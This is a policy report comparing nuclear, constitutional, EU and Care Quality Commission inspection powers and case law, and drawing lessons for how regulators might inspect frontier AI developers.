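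The Schedule lets inspectors have equipment dismantled or tested if it has endangered, or is likely to endanger, health or safety, or if a test would serve nuclear security. They must first consult the people they think appropriate about any dangers of the test. They can also order people not to disturb a place or object for as long as an investigation reasonably needs. They cannot compel anyone to hand over legally privileged documents.

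An inspector can also stop an activity that involves, or would involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The order, called a prohibition notice, can take effect immediately. The company may appeal to an employment tribunal, but must obey in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends the notice. A power to act on the spot would help an inspector who understands the risk but faces a slow head office. It would have been of limited use to Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors while they did not understand the bank's risks. A mistaken order can also be very expensive for the company.

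### International inspectors and undeclared sites

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They inspect states, and their rights come from agreements those states have signed. They therefore deal with the companies that run the plants through national governments. In the United States, the government gives site owners written notice of certain IAEA visits, according to CounselStack, a legal database.

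Under the standard agreement, which dates from 1972, a state accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. According to IAEA guidance, inspectors on routine inspections may go only to agreed "strategic points" in each facility and see the records that the state keeps under the agreement. They may make some of these visits at random and without notice, but state officials may go with them. A "special inspection" can cover other places, but the IAEA must first consult the state and has seldom carried one out.

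Iraq signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA but concealed a nuclear weapons programme. Inspection teams uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Annual inspections of the sites Iraq had declared had almost entirely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. They accept that the IAEA could have used its powers better, but they mostly blame the system. It worked well at deterring states from diverting declared material, but inspectors had no routine right to enter adjacent buildings and little information that would have given them a reason to ask.

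A regulator of AI developers could repeat this mistake by inspecting only the models that a company has listed or released. It might check each of them thoroughly and still miss a more capable, unlisted model that staff were using. To avoid this, the regulator would need an independent way to find out what else the company was running, such as records of its computing use or conversations with staff.

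The IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement. The IAEA's board approved its standard text in May 1997. States that adopt it must report on a much wider range of nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site, and they may collect environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared material.

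These visits usually require at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum falls to two hours if inspectors are already carrying out certain other inspections at the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Two hours is too short to remove a uranium enrichment plant, and traces of nuclear material are hard to clean away completely. Digital evidence is much easier to move or delete, so an AI inspection with the same notice period would be less effective.

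Negotiators had to compromise to get the Protocol approved. Rosenthal and colleagues note that its reporting lists leave out "dual-use" equipment, which has both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, and that states must report exports of listed equipment but not imports. Each state also decides whether to join, and the states that others most want to inspect may be the least willing. As of March 2009, six non-nuclear-weapon states with more than one nuclear facility, including Iran, had not adopted a Protocol. The IAEA counted 141 states with one in force at the end of March 2023.

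### The four demands at a nuclear plant

Suppose a plant's operator has restarted a reactor over the objections of the engineers who tested one of its safety valves, and the regulator hears about it.

Unannounced entry is easiest at American nuclear plants, where inspectors are already on site. British inspectors can also arrive without warning and do not need a warrant. For IAEA inspectors, a faulty valve would be outside their remit unless it affected their checks on nuclear material.

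The engineers could talk to an American resident inspector in the inspector's office, away from their managers. NRC rules allow inspectors to consult workers privately. People whom the NRC subpoenas for an interview may bring a lawyer, and the NRC can exclude the lawyer only if it has concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the inquiry. In Britain, the engineer may choose one person to attend, and the inspector decides whether to admit anyone else. The company's lawyer therefore has no automatic right to attend, although an anxious engineer might feel obliged to choose that lawyer.

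Both regulators could obtain the test results and the messages about the restart. British inspectors can obtain any document they need for an investigation, in any form, and can check the computers involved. The American rule is less specific, but it would cover messages about whether a reactor was fit to run, because they clearly relate to its licence. It is harder to know which of thousands of maintenance records matter, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse discovered.

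A British inspector could order the plant to leave the valve undisturbed and then have it tested or taken apart. An American inspector could look at the valve and its records, but section 50.70 does not expressly mention ordering new tests. The NRC's rules for sites that store spent fuel are clearer on this point. Operators must carry out the tests the NRC considers necessary or let the NRC do so.

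The British wording covers "any article or substance", which would fit an AI model badly. A server is plainly an article, but a court might not accept that a set of weights is one. Even if it did, the inspector would have to show a danger to health or safety, or a nuclear security reason, before testing the model. The power to have something left undisturbed would be easier to apply to AI. A plant may have to stay shut while an inspector keeps a valve in place, but an AI developer can save a copy of the disputed model and carry on working.

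## What courts allow inspectors to do

An AI developer could ask a court to stop an inspection even if a statute clearly authorised it. In the United States, the company would rely mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In Europe, it would rely on the human right to respect for private life and the home. Courts have let regulators demand documents fairly freely but have been more careful about letting them enter business premises. The leading cases involve businesses such as salt producers, junkyards and bakeries, so applying them to an AI company takes some guesswork.

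### Demands for documents in the United States

The main American case on document demands is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1950. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, had obtained a court order against several salt producers. It later demanded further reports on how they were obeying the order, without accusing anyone of breaking it. Two companies refused and called the demand a fishing expedition.

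In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that an agency's demand for information was a "fishing expedition", and upheld it anyway. Unlike a court, which waits for others to bring it disputes, an agency has to find out for itself when to act. It may therefore investigate on mere suspicion, or just to check that companies are obeying the law, and even "official curiosity" can be a sufficient motive. The demand must still be within the agency's authority and not too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

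A regulator with legal authority over AI safety could easily meet this standard for the messages and test records about one disputed release. A company could more easily challenge a demand for everything its staff wrote in a year. However, the Court expects a company to ask the agency for narrower terms before going to a judge, and the salt producers had not done so.

One of the companies warned that the Commission might next order car makers to include actual cars in their "reports". The Court replied that the power would not extend nearly that far. A model's weights are hard to classify because they are both information and the product itself. A legislature that wants inspectors to run a disputed model should probably grant that power expressly instead of relying on a general power to demand documents.

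The same judgment confirms that corporations have no constitutional protection against self-incrimination, so a developer could not withhold a safety report on the grounds that it revealed an offence. An individual tester could refuse to answer a question if the answer might help convict them of a crime, but could not refuse in order to protect the company.

### Warrants for business premises

In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement to routine inspections of business premises. The owner of a locked warehouse had refused to let a fire inspector in without a warrant during a routine citywide inspection, and a court gave him a suspended fine of $100. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It reasoned that inspectors alone should not decide whether to enter, and that because companies could already have a judge review a document demand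 before they suffered any penalty, they should have at least as much protection against a physical search.

The Court was careful not to question licensing programmes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale. Companies could still challenge such programmes case by case. But a law that made inspection a condition of releasing a model would be easier to defend in court than one that let inspectors visit whenever they chose.

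In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a business owner who had refused to let a workplace safety inspector into the employees' area without a warrant, although the statute expressly allowed inspectors to enter "without delay". Nobody had complained about the business, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. It had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused again when the government returned with a court order.

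The victory was narrow, because the Court held that the agency could get a warrant without any evidence of a violation. It only had to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in different industries. A judge could also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector could still arrive by surprise. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the Fourth Amendment allows warrants only on "probable cause" and that the majority was inventing a weaker kind.

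The majority also expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant. The dissent in *See* had already given some reason to doubt this, noting that in Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, residents refused 2,540 of 16,171 requests. A frontier developer with a large legal department and valuable secrets would be more likely than most businesses to insist on a warrant.

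The Court remarked in *Barlow's* that an inspector needs no warrant to look at what the public can see, which suggests that anyone at an AI regulator could query a public chatbot without one. It also said that the government may use what employees report seeing at work, so a tester who described an overruled objection could supply the grounds for a warrant. But the Court rejected the workplace safety agency's claim that its inspectors could go through a broad range of company records without a warrant.

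### Closely regulated industries

The U.S. Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries, reasoning that people who enter them know to expect inspectors. At first it stressed a long tradition of regulation, as in the liquor trade. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a stone quarry, the Court held that the thoroughness and regularity of the rules matter more than their age. Otherwise, it observed, a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power could never qualify.

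The U.S. Supreme Court set the current test in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he dismantled cars and sold the parts, and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither, so they copied identification numbers from the cars and parts in the yard and found that some were stolen. New York law allowed such inspections without a warrant during business hours.

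The Court upheld the search. It first found that New York closely regulated the trade. Operators had to register, pay a fee, keep detailed records and display their registration number, and they could lose their licence for breaking the rules. An inspection without a warrant must then meet three conditions:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
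3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that inspectors will come and what they may look at, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

Stolen cars pass through a junkyard quickly, so the Court accepted that surprise was essential. It also did not object to police officers carrying out the inspection, or to the inspection leading to criminal charges.

States can give businesses more protection than the federal Constitution does. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court relied on the state constitution to reject the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. New York's AI regulator might therefore need a warrant where a federal inspector would not.

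The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggested that the exception was narrower than it had seemed. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

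The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It said that hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous" and that needing a licence did not make them closely regulated, since every business in Los Angeles needed one. Hotels also had to follow rules on taxes, prices and hygiene, but so did many other businesses. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, an analysis for SCOTUSblog, Little read the judgment as restricting the earlier doctrine.

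Under *Patel*, an officer can still demand records simply by filling in a form, and the owner can ask a judge to cancel the demand. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the register before the hearing, the officer can guard it until then. A company's messages are harder to guard because staff can delete them from anywhere, but an order to preserve them would serve the same purpose.

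### How a frontier developer would fare

A frontier developer would probably not count as closely regulated under current American law. The few rules specific to frontier developers are recent, and most of the other rules they must follow also apply to ordinary software companies. A court could well compare an AI model to a hotel, which criminals can misuse but which is not dangerous in itself.

The comparison has weaknesses. *Dewey* shows that an industry does not have to be old to count as closely regulated. Some developers have also warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so their lawyers would find it awkward to argue that the business poses no special danger. But the government would need evidence that developing frontier models is itself dangerous, and not just what some customers do with them.

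Licensing would help the government's case, but a licence alone would not be enough after *Patel*. It would need to come with rules on matters such as testing, security and record-keeping that are detailed enough for every developer to expect inspections. The statute would also have to specify who may inspect, what they may see and roughly how often. The Court has accepted inspections of mines at least four times a year and of junkyards on a "regular basis".

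An unannounced visit after a tip-off fits poorly within the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. If a regulator hears that managers have overruled their testers and arrives the next morning, it has chosen the company and the time at its own discretion, which the exception is partly meant to limit. A warrant would be safer, because the tip would help to justify it and a judge could issue it without alerting the developer. An AI inspection law should therefore include a quick procedure for warrants, so that it works whether or not the industry counts as closely regulated.

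### Compelled reports

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits what a government can make a company write. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on their rules for users' posts. They had to state whether they defined categories such as hate speech, misinformation and foreign political interference, and how they handled posts in those categories. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued.

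A lower court treated the reports as factual information about a product, which a state can require fairly easily. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed about the reports on those categories. It said they would force companies to reveal opinions on heated political questions. The state therefore had to meet a very demanding test called strict scrutiny, which meant showing that the requirement was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The court thought the requirement probably was not narrowly tailored, because a company could, for example, tell users whether it moderated a category without publishing a definition.

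The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California could still require companies to report their terms of service, or how they enforced those terms, if the reports did not have to mention controversial categories. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the provisions on those categories.

A few weeks before *X Corp.*, the same court ruled against another California law in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. That law required online platforms to assess how their designs might expose children to harmful but lawful material. According to AEI, an American think tank, the judges objected that this turned companies into censors for the state.

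An AI law could run into similar trouble if it made developers define misinformation or explain their chatbots' political views. A requirement to report test scores or security breaches should carry much less legal risk. Some safety reports fall in between. For example, a developer's estimate of the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon is partly a technical finding and partly an opinion about a disputed subject.

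Inspection powers have an advantage here because collecting existing test records does not require the company to write anything new. Confidentiality may also help, because the Ninth Circuit considered the public backlash that companies would face over their answers, and this would be a smaller concern if only a regulator read them. But the court also held that an opinion does not become ordinary commercial speech when a company writes it into a policy, so a demand for documents could still raise the issue.

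### Trade secrets

Developers would also object that inspectors could expose their trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to get permission to sell its pesticides. The law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to consider it when reviewing rivals' applications.

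The outcome depended on what the government had promised. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew the terms and still chose to apply. Even where it might have a claim, it could seek compensation but could not simply block the disclosure.

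A government that licensed AI developers could use the same argument, by telling them in advance what they must reveal in return for a licence. Later cases suggest some limits. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which farmers must give up part of their crop. The Court said *Monsanto* was different because it concerned hazardous products. The government would therefore again have a stronger case if it could show that frontier AI is dangerous.

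Showing a secret to an inspector who keeps it confidential does much less harm than publishing it, so strict confidentiality rules would protect the regulator as well as the company. These rules would be especially important for model weights, since a leak could destroy most of their commercial value and expose the government to a very large claim.

xAI has tried these arguments against California's AB 2013. The law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes it as modest on its face but thinks the case is worth following for its constitutional arguments. xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague.

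On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But the judge also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the order as finding the trade secrets claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", so a developer that described its secrets more specifically might do better. In April xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

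### Entry in Europe

Two courts set most of the limits on inspections in Europe. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as every EU country. Most of the cases concern competition law, because the European Commission has been inspecting companies suspected of cartels for decades.

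The Court of Justice at first had little sympathy for companies that resisted inspection. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the European Commission suspected Hoechst, a German chemical company, of fixing plastics prices. Hoechst refused to admit the Commission's inspectors from January until April 1987 because they had no judicial warrant. The Court held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises, and upheld a fine for the delay. But it also held that EU law protects everyone from arbitrary or disproportionate interference. If a company resists, the Commission needs help from national authorities and must follow national rules, including any requirement for a warrant.

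The Strasbourg court later gave companies more protection. In *Colas Est v France* (2002), French officials investigating road builders had raided 56 companies at once without a warrant and taken several thousand documents. The law let the officials decide the number, length and scale of their inspections. The court held that business premises can count as a "home" under the Convention, and that the French law had too few safeguards. It accepted, though, that governments may interfere more with a company's premises than with a private house.

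The Court of Justice took account of this six months later in *Roquette Frères* (2002), which concerned a French company the Commission suspected of taking part in a cartel. The Court held that a national judge who authorises the use of force must check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the Commission to explain its suspicions in some detail but may not demand its file, partly because the Commission may need to keep its sources anonymous. The same limit would be valuable in an AI case, where the source may be one of only a few testers who worked on the model. Article 75a of the EU AI Act also provides for judicial authorisation.

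European law does not always require a warrant in advance. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials had inspected a bakery company without one and fined it for refusing to let them examine some of its correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights held that a thorough review afterwards could have made up for the missing warrant. The Czech courts had never properly examined whether the inspection was necessary, so the company won. Regulators therefore have more flexibility than under American law, but they may learn only years later that an inspection was unlawful.

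Inspectors may follow up evidence they come across by chance, but they may not use one investigation to look for evidence on another matter. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Commission had told its inspectors about a second, unrelated complaint before they visited the German railway company. They found papers relevant to that complaint, and the Commission used them to order two more inspections. The Court of Justice annulled both. AI inspectors who entered an office to examine one model would need to follow the same rule for the company's other models.

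Two rulings from 2025 continue this trend. In *Italgomme Pneumatici v Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Italian law gave tax inspectors too much discretion over when to enter business premises and what to examine there, with too little review by judges. In *Michelin v Commission*, the EU's General Court annulled part of a decision to inspect the tyre maker, because the Commission lacked strong enough evidence for one of the periods it wanted to investigate. An AI regulator in Europe would therefore be wise to record its reasons before it visits.

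### Answers and lawyers' papers

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove that it broke the law, but that the European Commission may not force it to admit the breach. The case arose when a French chemical company objected to a written demand in a plastics investigation. The Commission could ask who attended a meeting, for example, but could not require the company to confess that those present had fixed prices. In an AI case, the equivalent would be to ask when testers objected to a release and who read their objection, without asking the developer to agree that the release was unlawful.

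Individuals have stronger rights. Ernest Saunders, the chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had to answer government inspectors' questions about a takeover or risk prison. Prosecutors then read transcripts of his interviews to the jury. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the Strasbourg court held that this use of his answers made his trial unfair. Authorities may still use documents that exist independently of the suspect's will, such as papers seized under a warrant. Section 174 of Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* reflects this ruling by keeping most compelled statements out of criminal trials.

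The Court of Justice went further in *DB v Consob* (2021). Italy's financial regulator had fined a man for insider dealing, plus another €50,000 for putting off an interview and then declining to answer questions. The Court held that a regulator may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could expose them to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. This right to silence does not excuse refusing to attend an interview or repeatedly delaying it. It would also give little protection to an AI tester whose answers put only the company at risk.

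American and EU law differ on whether investigators can obtain a company's communications with its own lawyers. In *Upjohn v United States* (1981), a drug company's general counsel had asked its managers about possible bribes to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that the tax authorities could not obtain the managers' replies, although they could ask the managers about the underlying facts. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), inspectors had copied emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer at an office near Manchester. English law would normally have protected such emails, but the Court of Justice held that EU competition law did not. It reasoned that lawyers who depend on a company for their salary are less independent than outside lawyers.

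If EU courts apply the same rule to AI inspections, which seems likely, a developer could not hide a dispute about a release by copying in its legal department, but it could still send the most sensitive questions to an outside law firm. In the United States, genuine legal advice from in-house lawyers would still be protected, so an inspector would do better to ask the testers directly what they had found.

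## How the Care Quality Commission enters, interviews and obtains records

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects hospitals, care homes, GP surgeries and other care services in England. Its inspectors can question any worker in private and demand records that a provider keeps elsewhere, and both powers would be useful for inspecting an AI company. Parliament set them out in sections 62 to 65 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*.

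### Entry without suspicion

Section 62 lets an inspector enter and inspect "regulated premises" whenever the CQC considers this "necessary or expedient" for its regulatory work. The CQC does not need a complaint or suspicion, and could send an inspector simply because nobody had visited for a while. The section does not require notice or restrict the hours of entry. Inspectors must show proof of their authority if asked.

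Regulated premises include anywhere a provider carries on an activity that requires registration, and any property that an English NHS body or local authority owns or controls. They also include vehicles, so an inspector can board an ambulance. The inspector only needs to reasonably believe that a place qualifies, which makes it harder for a provider to delay a visit by arguing about definitions. The official notes to the *Health and Social Care Act 2008* explain that inspectors have no right to enter a person's home without consent just because the person receives care there.

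None of the four sections mentions a warrant or the use of force, so an inspector does not need a judge's permission to visit but has no power under these sections to break down a locked door. The Department of Health's *Review of Health and Care Powers of Entry* (2014) lists powers to search under warrant for the regulators of fertility clinics and human tissue, but not for the CQC. It also records that the CQC had used section 62 on 42,399 occasions in the previous 12 months. The lack of a right to force entry is probably not much of a problem in health care, given that many visits and the difficulty of moving a ward full of patients while an inspector waits outside.

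The phrase "necessary or expedient" also gives the CQC wide discretion. If a law on inspecting AI developers used the same wording, a developer would probably cite the *Italgomme* ruling on Italy's tax inspectors to challenge it.

### Records, computers and private interviews

Once inside, inspectors may use section 63 to examine how staff run the place and treat patients, copy any document, take photographs and make recordings, and seize documents or "other items". They may also check any computer used in connection with records. An inspector who is a doctor or nurse may also examine a patient in private if there is reason to believe the patient is not receiving proper care.

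Inspectors can require anyone "holding or accountable for" a record to produce it at the premises, even if it is kept elsewhere. The word "accountable" extends this duty to a manager whose contractor stores the files. Computer records must be in a legible form that inspectors can take away, which means unencrypted, according to the official notes. CQC's *Accessing digital records on site visits* states that providers need a valid reason to refuse to show inspectors digital records.

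Under section 64, the CQC can also demand documents and information without visiting. In *Can the CQC demand information?*, the law firm Weightmans advises care providers to take such a demand very seriously because it "almost certainly means" that the CQC has concerns and is considering enforcement. Weightmans sells advice on answering these demands, so it has some reason to sound alarmed, but its warning suggests that the CQC does not send them routinely.

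The interview power covers managers, company directors and "any person working at the premises". That last phrase is clearer than "officers and agents" in the American banking statute, because it plainly includes a hospital cleaner or a temporary nurse. The Act provides for these interviews to be in private, so an employer has no right to sit in.

### Whether a worker must answer

Under section 63, an inspector needs a patient's consent for an interview but not a worker's. This suggests that a worker cannot simply decline to meet the inspector, but the section does not expressly require the worker to answer questions. An inspector could argue that a silent worker is obstructing the interview or withholding the "assistance" that section 63 lets inspectors demand. A criminal court might well want clearer statutory wording before convicting anyone for staying silent.

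Section 65 largely fills this gap. It lets ministers make regulations requiring people to explain things to the CQC, which they did in regulation 10 of *The Care Quality Commission (Registration) Regulations 2009* (2009). If the CQC considers an explanation necessary or expedient, a provider's directors and employees must give one at a time and place the CQC chooses. The explanation can concern a document inspectors have seen or any other matter the CQC is dealing with. A nurse who said nothing in an interview on the ward could therefore receive a formal request to explain the same events.

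The duty also covers anyone who helps provide the care, as well as companies that supply equipment or premises and those companies' staff. A similar rule for AI would cover a cloud company that rents computers to a developer, and the cloud company's employees, who might know which models the developer was running.

Neither section 65 nor regulation 10 deals with self-incrimination, whereas Britain's financial and nuclear legislation both restrict the use of compelled answers against the person who gave them. A care worker might be able to rely on the general privilege against self-incrimination as a "reasonable excuse" for staying silent. *CQC Prosecutions*, a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that once the CQC treats someone as a suspect in a criminal investigation, that person can choose to make no comment. A law on AI inspections should deal with self-incrimination expressly,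 since a tester who has to ask a lawyer before speaking will probably say less.

### A small fine and a large threat

Obstructing an inspector without reasonable excuse is an offence, and so is failing to supply a document or an explanation. The maximum fine is level 4 on the standard scale, which the *Sentencing Act 2020* (2020) sets at £2,500. The CQC can also deal with the offence through a fixed penalty of £300, according to its *Penalties and fines for offences*. The fixed penalty is higher, at £1,250, for a provider that fails to update its statement of purpose, a document describing its services.

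Providers nevertheless have good reason to cooperate, because they need the CQC's registration to operate. Running a service without it can bring an unlimited fine or 12 months in prison. *The Care Quality Commission*, by the barristers Green and Jackson (2020), describes how the CQC can add conditions to a registration at any time, for example by limiting how many residents a care home may take. The CQC can also suspend or cancel the registration. In urgent cases, a condition or suspension takes effect even if the provider appeals. A care home that has to stop accepting new residents could easily lose more than £2,500 in a week.

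Courts sometimes punish unregistered providers lightly. In October 2018, inspectors visited a private GP service in Lancashire after a pharmacist raised concerns. The company admitted operating without registration, and two years later, in November 2020, a court fined it £8,000 plus costs (CQC, *Lancashire GP service fined, following Care Quality Commission prosecution*, 2020). A fine of that size would have little effect on a large business. Registration works mainly because legitimate providers want to stay registered.

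The threat of closure is also weaker against a big hospital, because the CQC could not close one unless its patients had somewhere else to go. Bank supervisors hesitate to close large banks for a similar reason. Conditions are a more credible threat because the CQC can apply them to a single service. An AI regulator with the same power could forbid a developer to release its next model until inspectors had seen the test records, without restricting its existing products.

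### Mid Staffordshire and the "well-led" judgement

CQC inspections took much of their modern form after a scandal at Stafford Hospital. The hospital belonged to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (a trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals). According to *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings*, a study of GP surgeries, excess deaths and poor care at the hospital became a national issue, and the government announced a public inquiry in June 2010. The barrister Robert Francis led the inquiry, which reported in February 2013.

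Earlier regulators had missed the trouble for years. The Healthcare Commission, which then assessed NHS care, relied heavily on trusts' own declarations that they met national standards. In February 2008 another regulator, Monitor, gave the trust "foundation" status, which brought greater independence. Weeks later, the Healthcare Commission opened an investigation, partly because of the trust's high death rates. Staff had known much more than the regulators. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that colleagues had threatened her after she complained that staff were falsifying waiting times. An inspector who had spoken to her in private could have heard about this, even though the trust would not have declared it.

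The CQC had existed since 2009 and had its own weaknesses. Its hospital teams had two to five inspectors, who spent two or three days checking a trust against 28 standards. In September 2013 it began sending much larger teams. *How hospital survey teams function* describes CQC staff working alongside NHS doctors, nurses and managers, and members of the public with experience of hospital care. A very senior clinician or manager chaired each team, which split into smaller groups to inspect different services.

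The new teams also rated hospitals on whether they were safe, effective, caring, responsive and "well-led", so inspectors judged the leadership itself as well as the quality of the care. Dzikiti (2026) explains for the CQC, in *Third Witness Statement of Chris Dzikiti*, that an NHS trust's overall rating now rests on the assessment of its leadership.

Staff evidence can make this judgement uncomfortable for executives. HSJ's *Half trust's staff told CQC they had 'no confidence' in its leaders* reports that more than half of the staff at one trust told the CQC they had no confidence in the executive leadership, and only 16 per cent said they did. After a recent well-led inspection, King's College Hospital in London acknowledged that staff "need to feel safe when they raise concerns". Testing a hospital's equipment could not reveal either of these things, and an AI inspectorate that only tested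 models would miss the same kind of evidence.

The judgement can be hard to interpret, though. East Cheshire NHS Trust's *CQC Inspection Outcomes* (2026) reports that inspectors praised the "honesty, integrity and openness" of the trust's board and leaders but rated its leadership as "requires improvement". The trust announced the rating in March 2026, six months after the inspection in September 2025. That is a long wait even for a hospital, and a frontier developer could release several new models in that time.

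### Whether inspection made hospitals safer

The best evidence on the 2013 reform is disappointing. *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) used monthly data from 150 English trusts between April 2012 and June 2016. In the year from September 2013, the CQC inspected 66 of these trusts under the new system and 46 under the old one, and did not inspect the other 38. The study compared how often patients in each group had harmful falls or developed pressure ulcers (skin wounds caused by lying still for too long).

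Neither type of inspection produced a clinically significant improvement. Both problems were already becoming less common before the inspections. In trusts that had the new type, harmful falls were dropping by about 2 per 10,000 patients each month before inspection and by 0.4 afterwards. The decline slowed similarly in uninspected trusts, from 2.5 to 0.6, so the slowdown is not evidence that inspections made matters worse.

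The study has limitations. The CQC did not choose hospitals at random, and 27 per cent of those that got the new inspection were already in "special measures", a form of close supervision for failing trusts, compared with none of those that got the old one. In some other industries, researchers have studied inspections that regulators assigned at random. Hospitals also reported their own figures, so a hospital can look more dangerous when its staff become more careful about reporting falls. Above all, falls and pressure ulcers mostly reflect nursing care, so neither might change at a hospital where managers had started listening to dissenting surgeons.

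Hospitals knew about these inspections 16 to 20 weeks in advance, which may also matter because it gave them ample time to prepare. Pressure ulcers fell after the announcement in trusts awaiting the old type of inspection, but this effect disappeared when Castro-Avila and colleagues compared more closely matched hospitals.

A separate analysis, *Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspections reduce adverse events on acute hospitals*, looked at the same two problems over the same period, but separated the 47 trusts that had not been improving before their inspection from those that had. It reports a benefit for hospitals with poor performance, which is plausible because they had the most to fix. But hospitals selected for a bad run tend to improve anyway, so inspection may not have caused some of the improvement.

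Research on other services has mostly found little link between inspections and performance. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* covers GP surgeries from 2014 to 2019 and finds no overall association between inspections and prescribing. Prescribing changed slightly after inspections, but the changes varied with the rating a surgery received and cancelled out. Earlier studies of maternity and emergency departments found no link between inspection scores and performance either before or after a visit. This is arguably more worrying, because it raises doubts about whether the scores measured the right things.

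Routine CQC inspections probably did not have a large effect on the average hospital. They could still be worthwhile if they uncover a few terrible hospitals, a benefit that studies of averages can easily miss. An AI inspectorate would find it even harder to show that its inspections were worthwhile, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they have no equivalent of hospitals' monthly count of patient falls.

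### The decline after 2019 and the repairs since

The CQC used its legal powers less after 2019, although the powers themselves were not reduced. Dash (2024), in *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, found that the CQC carried out 6,700 inspections and assessments in 2023, compared with almost 15,800 in 2019. The pandemic explains part of the gap, but the worst of it was over by 2023. New computer systems worked badly, and providers waited months for reports. Some overall ratings combined the results of inspections several years apart, which Dash thought "cannot be credible or right".

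In 2023 the CQC had also moved its inspectors out of specialist departments and into mixed local teams. Dash concluded that the CQC had lost expertise and, as a result, credibility among the people it inspected. It had made the same mistake in 2009, when it started out with generalist inspectors, and had corrected it in 2013 after heavy criticism. Machine-learning researchers would probably lose respect just as quickly for inspectors who did not understand their work.

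Mike Richards agreed with Dash in a parallel review published by CQC (2024), and noted that some providers had waited several years for a new inspection. In its response, CQC (2024) accepted the main recommendations of both reviews and promised at least three chief inspectors, to lead on hospitals, primary care and adult social care.

Some of the repairs have gone well. At the start of 2025, about 500 assessment reports were stuck waiting for processing, and by December CQC (2025) had cut this to four. It also set a target of 9,000 assessments by the end of September 2026, and had passed 9,646 by late August, according to CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*. But if the count began in April 2025, when CQC set the target, the rate is only roughly 570 a month, about the same as in 2023 and less than half the rate in 2019.

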